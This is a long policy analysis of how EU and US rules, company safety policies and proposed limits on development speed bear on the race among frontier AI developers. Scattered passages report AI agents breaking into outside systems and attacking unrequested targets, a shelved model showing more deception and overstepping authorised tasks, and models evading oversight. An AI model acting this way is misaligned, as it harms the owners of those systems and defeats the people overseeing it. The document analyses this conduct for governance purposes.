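On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said publicly that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their models' break-ins, following up on its earlier requests (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response.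 It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Three months after the first requests, the Commission was still asking questions. An open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged it to go further, from evaluations to removal from the market and fines. This pace is normal for the Commission. Christoph notes that it opened a case against the social network X within months of the Digital Services Act's main duties taking effect, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. An AI developer may replace a model several times before such a case ends.

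The AI Office also has few people for this work. Stan put its evaluation unit at 36 staff in July 2026, and the New York Times reported about 40 in the safety unit in September (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected 5 to 15 companies to have models with systemic risk. That would leave roughly three to eight people per company to read every model report, follow up incidents and prepare any evaluation. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030, according to Christoph.

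Outsiders can help with enforcement. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says that the Scientific Panel has 60 members and that the Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Another channel lets companies that build on a model report its provider. These channels matter because the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, a basic weakness that the open letter's signatories are right to point out. An employee may know that a test was too short, but a customer usually won't.

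### What the largest fine deters

Gan's model of the race gives a rough idea of which breaches a fine would deter. Suppose that three developers are level, so each has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize, and that one of them skips required tests and arrives a month early. At Gan's contest sensitivity of κ = 0.075, its odds against each rival rise by a factor of e^0.075, or 1.078. Its chance of winning becomes

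1.078 / (1.078 + 1 + 1) = 35.0%,

a gain of about 1.7 percentage points.

If the developer's annual revenue is $50 billion, the largest fine is $1.5 billion. The month gains it 1.7% of the prize, so even a fine that is certain to follow deters it only if the prize is worth less than about $90 billion. The limit is lower for a longer head start or a less certain fine:

| Head start gained | Rise in the chance of winning | Prize below which a certain maximum fine deters | Prize below which a one-in-ten chance of that fine deters |
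|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.7 points | $89 billion | $8.9 billion |
| 3 months | 5.2 points | $29 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 6 months | 10.6 points | $14 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 12 months | 21.8 points | $6.9 billion | $0.7 billion |

The prize could easily be larger than any of these amounts. Suppose that each of the three developers is worth $500 billion and that the prize is half their combined value, the proportion Gan assumes. The prize is then $750 billion, and a month's head start is worth about $12.7 billion, more than eight times the maximum fine.

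These figures depend on Gan's value of κ, which has not been measured. If a head start matters half as much, the limit for a one-month gain roughly doubles, to about $180 billion. The calculation also assumes that the breach saves a month, that rivals don't respond, that the developer cares only about average outcomes, and that the Commission fines it once. Earlier sales would make the shortcut more attractive, while damage to the company's reputation and the added danger to its own business would make it less attractive.

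Assuming the maximum fine overstates the penalty a developer is likely to face. In 2025, the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms (CFG, *Enforcement spotlight*, 2025). That law allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, but Apple's was less than 0.2%. The AI Act's maximum also depends on the previous year's turnover, so a developer whose revenue has doubled to $50 billion within a year faces a fine of at most $750 million, rather than the $1.5 billion it would face if the maximum were based on current revenue.

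The same percentage also produces very different fines for different rivals. Christoph calculates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, because turnover includes advertising and everything else it sells. By the same arithmetic, a fine of that size, if it were certain to be imposed, would deter a shortcut that gains one month for any prize worth up to about €530 billion. A company that sells little besides AI competes for the same prize but risks a much smaller fine, so it has more reason to take the shortcut.

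Even a fine large enough to prevent every breach would cost nothing to a developer that completed its tests and still arrived first.

### What losing the European market costs

Exclusion from the market can cost much more than a fine. Suppose EU customers provide a fifth of the developer's $50 billion in revenue, or $10 billion a year. The maximum fine then equals less than eight weeks of European sales. If the Commission kept the company's models off the market for six months, the company would lose $5 billion in sales. If all of that revenue were profit, the loss would deter the developer from seeking a one-month gain for prizes up to almost $300 billion.

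A developer that stops serving European customers loses their revenue but saves the cost of serving them. If chips are scarce, it can use the freed computing power for customers elsewhere or for research. The European Commission would normally act against a particular model rather than the whole company. If the developer can offer an older model that complies, it loses only the extra sales that the newer one would have brought.

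Forcing the leader to withdraw its model from the European market affects its competition with rivals, which a fine does not. Customers who can't buy the model may sign contracts with a rival, build their software around the rival's model and stay with it afterwards. Of all the Commission's powers, withdrawal therefore comes closest to reducing the reward for being first, but it applies only to a company that has broken the rules or whose model is dangerous.

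### Selling everywhere except Europe

A developer can avoid both penalties by releasing a model in other markets and keeping it out of the EU until ready to comply. In the example, delaying the European release by a month breaks no rule and costs about $830 million in sales, little more than half the maximum fine. The company keeps its month's lead elsewhere, and its researchers can use the model during the delay. A developer in a hurry will therefore pay no more for compliance than its European sales are worth.

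Companies have delayed or withheld AI products in Europe before:

- Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in about 180 countries and territories in May 2023, but not to the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information.
- Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold its coming Llama models that process images as well as text, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its licence for the Llama 3.2 vision models, released that September, excluded companies and individuals based in the EU.
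- Apple brought its Apple Intelligence features to iPhones in the EU in spring 2025, about five months after their American release. It had blamed the Digital Markets Act.

These cases show that large companies will accept a delay in Europe. They are weak evidence about the AI Act, because its systemic-risk duties did not yet apply and the disputes concerned personal data or competition law. They also do not suggest that a European delay slows development, since all three companies kept improving their models in the meantime.

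It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer is holding back a model. When journalists asked in September 2026 which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU, the Commission declined to comment, according to Cornelißen. Availability matters legally because, on the narrow reading of the Act, a company has no duties for a version it has not supplied in the EU.

The size of the EU market, however, gives companies a reason to stay and comply. Real Instituto Elcano's *Risk without borders* explains that EU policymakers counted on the "Brussels Effect", in which foreign companies and governments adopt European rules because the market is too large to ignore. Following one set of procedures is often cheaper for a company than following two. Google did bring Bard to the EU, and Apple did bring its features. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code of Practice.

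The Brussels Effect is likely to be stronger for tests than for waiting times. A developer can use the results of its dangerous-capability tests in every country at no extra cost, and a safeguard built for Europe can protect Americans too. But the company doesn't have to delay its American release until the European tests are complete. The EU's rules can therefore improve safety work worldwide while barely changing the pace of the race elsewhere.

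### Competition between governments

Governments face a problem similar to the developers'. Strict rules reduce dangers that threaten every country, but a government that adopts them alone may lose investment, companies and early access to the best models. Each government therefore has a reason to regulate less strictly than it would if it were sure the others would adopt strict rules too.

The EU faces this pressure because it wants to be a competitor as well as a regulator. Real Instituto Elcano reports that private investment in AI in the United States reached nearly $110 billion in 2024, more than five times Europe's total. The US government has set out to make American AI the global standard and has mostly avoided regulating it. The EU responded in 2025 with its own plan for computing power, data and skills, including 19 "AI factories", and began to simplify its digital rules. The institute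 finds that this rivalry often pushes safety concerns aside.

The clearest result is the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports that talks between the Parliament and member states broke down at one stage over the rules for machinery and medical devices. The amendments still took effect on 27 July 2026, postponing the main duties for high-risk systems such as recruitment software from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

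The legislators did not change the rules for general-purpose models, and enforcement of those rules began on the original date. The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office's role, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. So fear of falling behind has not weakened the written rules for frontier developers. It has had more effect on the resources for enforcing them and on the willingness to add new ones. The Omnibus added to the shortage of resources by making the AI Office's small staff responsible for many AI systems that providers build on their own models.

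Uuk cites New York Times reporting that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation and that a shortage of staff and money had hampered enforcement. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners were undecided about regulating AI more strictly because doing so could harm the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow. According to the Financial Times, also cited by Uuk, the Commission has warned that fierce competition is pushing powerful models onto the market without enough safety testing.

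After the Hugging Face break-in, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's own party, accused the Commission of failing to keep pace with AI. He said that its working methods did not suit a fast-changing field and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. He also complained that it had neglected AI liability since the start of its term. The Commission can reply that it used its new powers within three weeks and that a careful case takes time, especially when the law is unclear about testing before release.

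Competition between governments also makes the threat of withdrawal less credible. If the Commission removed the best available model from the market, European companies would lose it while their American competitors kept it. The further ahead the model was, the more its removal would hurt them, so the Commission would find it hardest to act against the developer that was winning the race. The harm would be smaller if a rival offered a model almost as good, which has usually been the case, and a temporary restriction would do less harm than a recall. A fine would not deprive European customers of anything, but a developer with $50 billion in revenue and the prospect of gaining several hundred billion would also find it easier to accept.

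## Release tests in the United States and company policies tied to rivals

If the European Commission withdraws a leading developer's model from the EU market, the company can keep selling it in the United States. An American regulator would be harder to avoid, because the leading developers have their headquarters, most of their researchers and many of their customers in the country. How much US rules restrain these companies depends on who can stop a release and on what evidence. As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed any of the bills that would let a regulator block a frontier model, and the laws in force leave the release decision to the developer.

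### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). One of them, California's SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

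Such a developer must publish and follow a safety policy, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The framework explains how the company tests for catastrophic risk, which safeguards it applies, and how it reviews both before it releases a model or uses one extensively itself. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. With each new model, the company publishes a report that summarises its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them.

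No official has to approve the report, so the developer alone decides whether the evidence justifies a release. If the developer breaks its own framework, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. By the same calculation as for EU fines, a $1 million penalty that is sure to be imposed deters a one-month shortcut only if the prize is worth less than about $59 million.

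SB 53 is clearer than the EU AI Act about internal use. A large developer must manage the catastrophic risks of using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks. In the earlier example of models A, B and C, the state could learn about A while staff were still using it to build B, but the Office cannot order them to stop.

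Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, notes that the state definitions generally require actual harm, such as death or injury, but also cover models that use deception to evade their developer's controls. Developers might therefore not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

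The compute threshold in SB 53 is a larger gap. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it, so the law does not count them as frontier models or require Anthropic to publish reports on them.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court could have judged the decision to release. The governor and legislature later agreed on amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to SB 53, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

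### The White House Accord

President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the term that Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

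1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

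The accord imposes no penalties or new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump vowed the same day not to "stifle" the technology. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

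The companies added deadlines on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a first board review. The auditors' work has no deadline, so a company could release several models before its first audit is finished.

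The accord improves on a single company's pledge because the main American rivals accepted the same commitments at the same time, so none of them loses ground to the others by hiring an auditor. It also covers training, which most product law does not. But each company sets its own minimum standards, and an auditor who checks whether controls work as intended may pass a company whose controls were designed to do little. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could reduce this problem if the standards are specific.

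Critics had objected to voluntary commitments before the signing. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). They asked Congress to let the government set binding standards and to require independent audits. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, similarly called for a law requiring every AI company to accept independent monitors. Such a law would remove the advantage of staying outside a voluntary scheme.

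### Approval before release

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a stricter system, approval regulation, in which a company may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it on the evidence of experiments. American regulators treat drugs and aircraft this way. *Certified Safe* adapts the procedure for aircraft to AI models above a large compute threshold:

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, gives a timetable and estimates how its capabilities will grow. Training may begin only once the regulator has verified the agreed safety and security measures and authorised the run.
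2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists the requirements for a legal release. The developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each of them.
3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card with the conditions of legal use and the safety measures that must continue after release.

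SB 53 lets a developer release a model without any action by the state, while approval regulation makes it wait for permission. The evidence needed for approval is difficult to produce. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that regulators would need a complete list of requirements and reliable experiments for each one, and that a compute threshold may select the wrong models. A developer could also break the rules by using a model internally without permission.

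The first step could slow development as well as sales. Suppose a developer trains a new model every six months and authorisation takes six weeks. If the company can apply while training the previous model, it loses no time. If it must wait for that model's final test results before applying, each cycle lasts almost seven and a half months, and the company trains about a fifth fewer models over the same period. Its researchers could still improve their methods in smaller experiments below the threshold.

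In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. He argues that transparency laws were right while the risks were unclear but are no longer enough. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

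The fourth risk is the most relevant to racing, but release controls address it least effectively, because a developer can keep using a model for research even when its release is blocked. Amodei expects that more aggressive rules may become necessary if AI systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

Anthropic's lobbying has been less ambitious than the essay. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the draft much weaker than the main House bill and argues that it could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

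In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposes compulsory evaluations of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

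Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique with the same title from the Institute for Security + Technology, points out that the requirement would therefore constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up. American drug law once had a similar weakness. A poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, and the law Congress passed the next year made companies submit evidence of safety but gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject a drug. Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. A short deadline keeps an inactive regulator from holding up developers, but CAISI would miss it most often when AI releases came fastest.

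### The bills in Congress

The House bill, the FRONTIER Act, began as a bipartisan proposal, introduced on 23 July 2026 by members including Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) reports that the July version also provided for suspending a model's development or deployment and would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures.

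The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act did not intend it to slow the industry. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Trahan promises protection "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive".

Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revised bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but would set no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could have trouble showing that a model was too dangerous to release, because the law would not define the safety requirements a model had to meet. The revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place.

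Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release of an advanced model, based on evidence from independent verification organisations. Schiff introduced it on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The administration's executive order of June 2026 focused on voluntary preclearance, according to Khan, so the bill would make preclearance a legal duty. A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would also allow limits on the speed of development.

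A separate bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). None of these proposals is law, and Congress moves slowly. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

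| Law or proposal | Who can stop a release | On what evidence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer | Its own assessments, under its own policy | In force |
| RAISE Act | The developer | Its own assessments, under its own policy | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House Accord | The developer, with board oversight | Internal checks and an external audit | Voluntary |
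| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer | A CAISI evaluation | Proposal |
| Amodei's proposal | The government | Third-party tests for four risks | Proposal |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The government | Independent verification, without binding federal standards | Bill |
| MONITOR Act | The government, whose approval is required | Independent verification | Bill |

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

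Until Congress passes such a bill, American developers mainly have to follow policies they write themselves. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports signs of a consensus on laws that impose this duty. Such laws make the exceptions in company policies legally important. If a policy lets a developer weaken a safeguard when a competitor does without it, the developer can do so without breaching its duty to follow the policy. Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need permission to make the change.

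OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information that supports this claim.

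Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set a less specific condition in 2025. It recommended some safeguards to the whole industry, because they protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them. Google's own adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This condition can apply without any particular release by a rival, and it does not require Google to stay ahead of the least careful developer.

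Anthropic's exception also covers development. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also dropped an earlier promise to pause training if safeguards fell behind. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic still committed to delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

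There is a serious case for such clauses, because an attacker who wants help with a weapon needs only one AI model that provides it. Once a rival has released such a model without safeguards, a second developer's safeguards protect few people but still restrict what its honest customers can do. In Gan's model of three developers, restraint by one also achieved far less than the same restraint imposed on all of them.

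This argument is much weaker for loss of control. Suppose two developers each have an independent 10% chance of disastrously losing control of a model. The chance of at least one disaster is 19%. If one developer halves its own risk, that chance falls to 14.5%, even if its rival changes nothing. A competitor's carelessness is therefore a poor reason for a developer to weaken the safeguards that keep its own model under control.

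The clauses also let each company cite the other's safeguards as a reason to weaken its own. Two developers might each have safeguards that block 95% of dangerous requests, and each might know its own rate but believe that its rival blocks only 90%. Each could then lower its own rate to 91% and still think itself the more careful. If each keeps underestimating the other by five percentage points, they can repeat the step without either knowingly breaking its policy. OpenAI's conditions make this less likely, because a public announcement and shared evidence would give the rival a chance to correct the mistake, but Google's wording has no such check.

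A legal minimum that the companies do not write would break this link for every developer it covered. If one American company released a model without the required safeguards, it would face a penalty, and its rivals' duties would not change. The marginal-risk argument would still apply to foreign developers outside the law's reach, particularly if they published a model's weights.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

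A company's own standards can still stop a release. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

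The decision is stronger evidence than a written promise because OpenAI gave up a planned product while its rivals could keep selling theirs. But OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision itself, and it has not always been so careful. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

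The episode also shows why a delayed release is weak evidence of slower development. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only about a month longer than planned for a new Astra model. Deciding not to sell GPT-6.1 Astra did not in itself prevent staff from using it for research or continuing work on its successor.

A cancelled release can slow development if researchers have to repair the model instead of improving the next one, or if the lost sales leave less money for computing power. The lost sales probably have little effect while investors are willing to replace the money. Basu reports that Altman postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions", but that OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion in private funding.

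To tell the two kinds of delay apart, a regulator would need to know when a developer finished training each model, when staff began to use it and how much it sped up their work. OpenAI proposes that independent assessors regularly examine developers' internal use of highly capable models and their progress towards self-improving AI. Such assessments could detect an acceleration that isn't visible from release dates, but Khan notes that there is still no agreed way to measure progress towards self-improving AI.

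## Laws that limit the speed of development

A developer can keep using a model for research after a regulator blocks its release. A law meant to slow development therefore has to apply earlier, to the company's computing power, its research or its internal use of models. In *AI Is Not A Product*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that AI regulation should shift from products to such inputs, though only some of his reasons concern racing.

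### From the product to the company

Leicht mainly objects that product rules weigh harms one field at a time. The knowledge and teaching skill that make a model a good tutor can also help a criminal, and a developer can't easily remove one use and keep the other. A regulator responsible for crime will count the crimes but not what pupils lose. Liability has the same defect, since a company pays for an injury however many other people its model has helped. Leicht adds that autonomous agents make it hard to trace harm to a developer or a user, and that some harm comes from no single product. For example, if smartphones and social media have damaged teenagers' mental health, no safety test of the first iPhone would have prevented it.

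Two of Leicht's examples concern the race directly. In the first, a developer desperate to keep up may launch an unsafe model and accept the penalty, which fits the earlier comparison between EU fines and the value of a lead. In the second, a company may lose control of a model that it uses only internally. Leicht thinks product rules do not cover such models, but the EU's Code of Practice does cover the development of models that a company later sells. If the company never sells the model, Leicht is right under the narrow reading of the AI Act.

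Leicht would regulate the companies that build frontier models, as well as control over data and computing power. He accepts that this would allow some scams and job losses that product rules might have prevented.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a version of this idea in which duties depend on the company, for instance on its annual spending on AI research and development, rather than on the computation used to train a particular model. The law could then cover everything a large developer builds, whether or not it sells the result. In the earlier example, the developer could no longer keep models A and B outside the rules by selling only C, and a more efficient training method would not exempt a dangerous model by bringing it below a compute threshold. California's SB 53 partly takes this approach,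 since its main duties depend on a developer's revenue, but it still covers only models above a compute threshold.

A limit on the speed of development can work only if the regulator can see all of a company's research and computing power. Regulating the company gives the regulator that view, but does not in itself slow the company down.

### Four ways to slow development

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four options for US law. The group would start with the simplest and move to harder ones as the government learned, but it would not combine the minimum shares with the age limit.

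| Option | What auditors measure | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Whether all computing power in use serves outside customers | Auditors with an employee's access; perhaps whistleblowers alone, if penalties are harsh |
| Minimum shares | Whether at least 70% of computing power serves outside customers and 25% goes to published safety research | The same auditors, and anyone who reads the published research |
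| Age limit | Whether the models used for AI research finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors who review what the models are doing |
| Risk cap | Each company's estimated existential risk, about 1% a month | Several outside assessors, whose estimates the government averages |

Requiring developers to use all their computing power to serve customers would pause training. The AI Futures Project regards such a pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready. Developers could prepare by generating training data in advance, and their engineers could still find ways to run models more efficiently. During the pause, no developer could extend its lead by spending more or fall behind by stopping. But announcing the pause in advance would give every developer a reason to rush one more training run, and the rewards for winning the race would remain when the pause ended.

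The minimum shares let companies keep most of their revenue and leave 5% of computing power for capability research, a tenth of what Gan assumes for racing developers. A developer could cheat by having a customer generate training data and send it back, so the rule would also forbid developers to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. A developer could also pass off capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could distinguish them, and would instead make the company publish the results and most of the code from its safety research. A company that used its safety computing power for capability research would then be paying for work that every rival could use. But a company that has to reveal everything will keep its best methods out of its safety experiments. The required share for safety research would therefore start at about 5% while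 auditors worked out what companies may keep secret.

Published safety research still improves capabilities somewhat. The AI Futures Project assumes that it adds as much as another 5% of computing power would, for an effective total of 10%. In Gan's model, holding all three developers to 10% lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 52%, and the larger safety share would lower it further. However, the restriction weakens with time. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, 5% of it after about 20 months will equal 50% of the starting amount. Most of the delay from a fixed percentage therefore comes early in the takeoff, when the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is worth least. A fixed percentage also gives companies a reason to buy more chips, so they would compete partly by building data centres.

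The age limit weakens the feedback loop in which each model helps to build the next. In the example of models A, B and C, the developer finishes A in April and uses it from May to train B. With a nine-month limit, it could not use A for this until the end of January and would need an older model's help to build B. It could sell A in the meantime, so the public might get a new model before the company's own researchers did. The limit therefore removes much of the private advantage of reaching a capability first. It is also a small burden if AI contributes little to research, so people who doubt that AI will accelerate its own development have less reason to oppose it. Auditors would have to decide which tasks count as AI research, and companies could misuse any exception for testing or safety work to avoid the limit. Legislators would also have to decide whether further training turns an old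 model into a new one.

Under the risk cap, outside assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company's operations over a coming period. The 1% figure comes from a worked example in which three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months. The total is about 42%, close to the 40% that the AI Futures Project thinks the United States could achieve by acting alone. But a successful slowdown lasts longer than 18 months, and over 30 months the same cap would allow a total of about 60%, so the monthly figure would have to be lower for a longer period. For comparison, the Federal Aviation Administration's limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

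A cap on risk avoids the acceleration that Gan found with compulsory safety research. It also rewards choices that a plain slowdown does not, such as adopting a safer training method that is ten times less efficient, or withdrawing a model that has tried to shape its successor. But nobody can verify the risk estimates. Companies would press assessors to find their models safe, and a government could use a harsh assessment to punish a company it disliked. Limits on computing power are harder to abuse, because the same percentage applies to everyone and auditors can measure the computing power used.

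The AI Futures Project would impose strict limits from roughly when companies would rather fire all their software engineers than give up AI. It would test milder versions now, starting with a safety share of 5–20%. Its members disagree about whether strict limits would do good today. They estimate that the United States could slow down alone for about a year before Chinese developers caught up.

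### What Amodei asks of the law, and what Anthropic does alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei, the head of a leading developer, calls for slower progress because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because agents in the Hugging Face break-in attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. He proposes outside evaluators inside every frontier company, limits on speed coordinated among companies in democratic countries, and talks with authoritarian governments.

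The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed at the end of November. It set out principles for a law and listed steps that Anthropic was taking on its own. Parekh (2026) summarises both in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

| Subject | What Amodei wants the law to require | What Anthropic has done alone |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | An employee's access at every frontier developer | Begun working with embedded evaluators |
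| Using a new frontier model to improve the next | A wait of 60 to 90 days | A wait of 14 days, with safety and security work exempt |
| Training and release | No training or deployment above set capability levels without matching gains in safety and security | Put off its next pretraining run from November to January at the earliest; paused general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve |

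The law would also require a risk assessment whenever a developer starts training a frontier model or using one internally. Government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as a release, which goes further than the aviation-style controls that Amodei proposed in June. He calls Anthropic's own steps experiments, so the company can end them when it likes. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees, including senior leaders of capability research, to safety and security work. This may be the step that sets the company back most because, unlike a late release, it takes people away from building the next model.

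Amodei likens the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model and found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate and supposes that six more generations of models remain. Even if all research stopped during every wait, the waits would add only 84 days. All of these delays are far shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes for. The nine-month age limit uses the same mechanism but lasts at least three times as long as his proposed legal wait.

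Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, believes that a slowdown of even a year or two would be too short, and that only many years could make the risk very small. He would pause AI research as soon as possible. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes developers can build AI safely if they work carefully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The necessary delay depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, and nobody has shown whether solving it would take two years or twenty.

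Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a different objection, about who makes the decision. He agrees that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but asks why the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its head called for a slowdown, and a leader can gain if everyone behind it slows down too. This criticism applies fully to voluntary steps, but less to a law under which outside testers could stop Anthropic's own training runs, provided that Anthropic does not write the law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised to change its draft bill after it was criticized. What the company lobbies for will be better evidence of its intentions than its head's essays.

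### A power to limit growth

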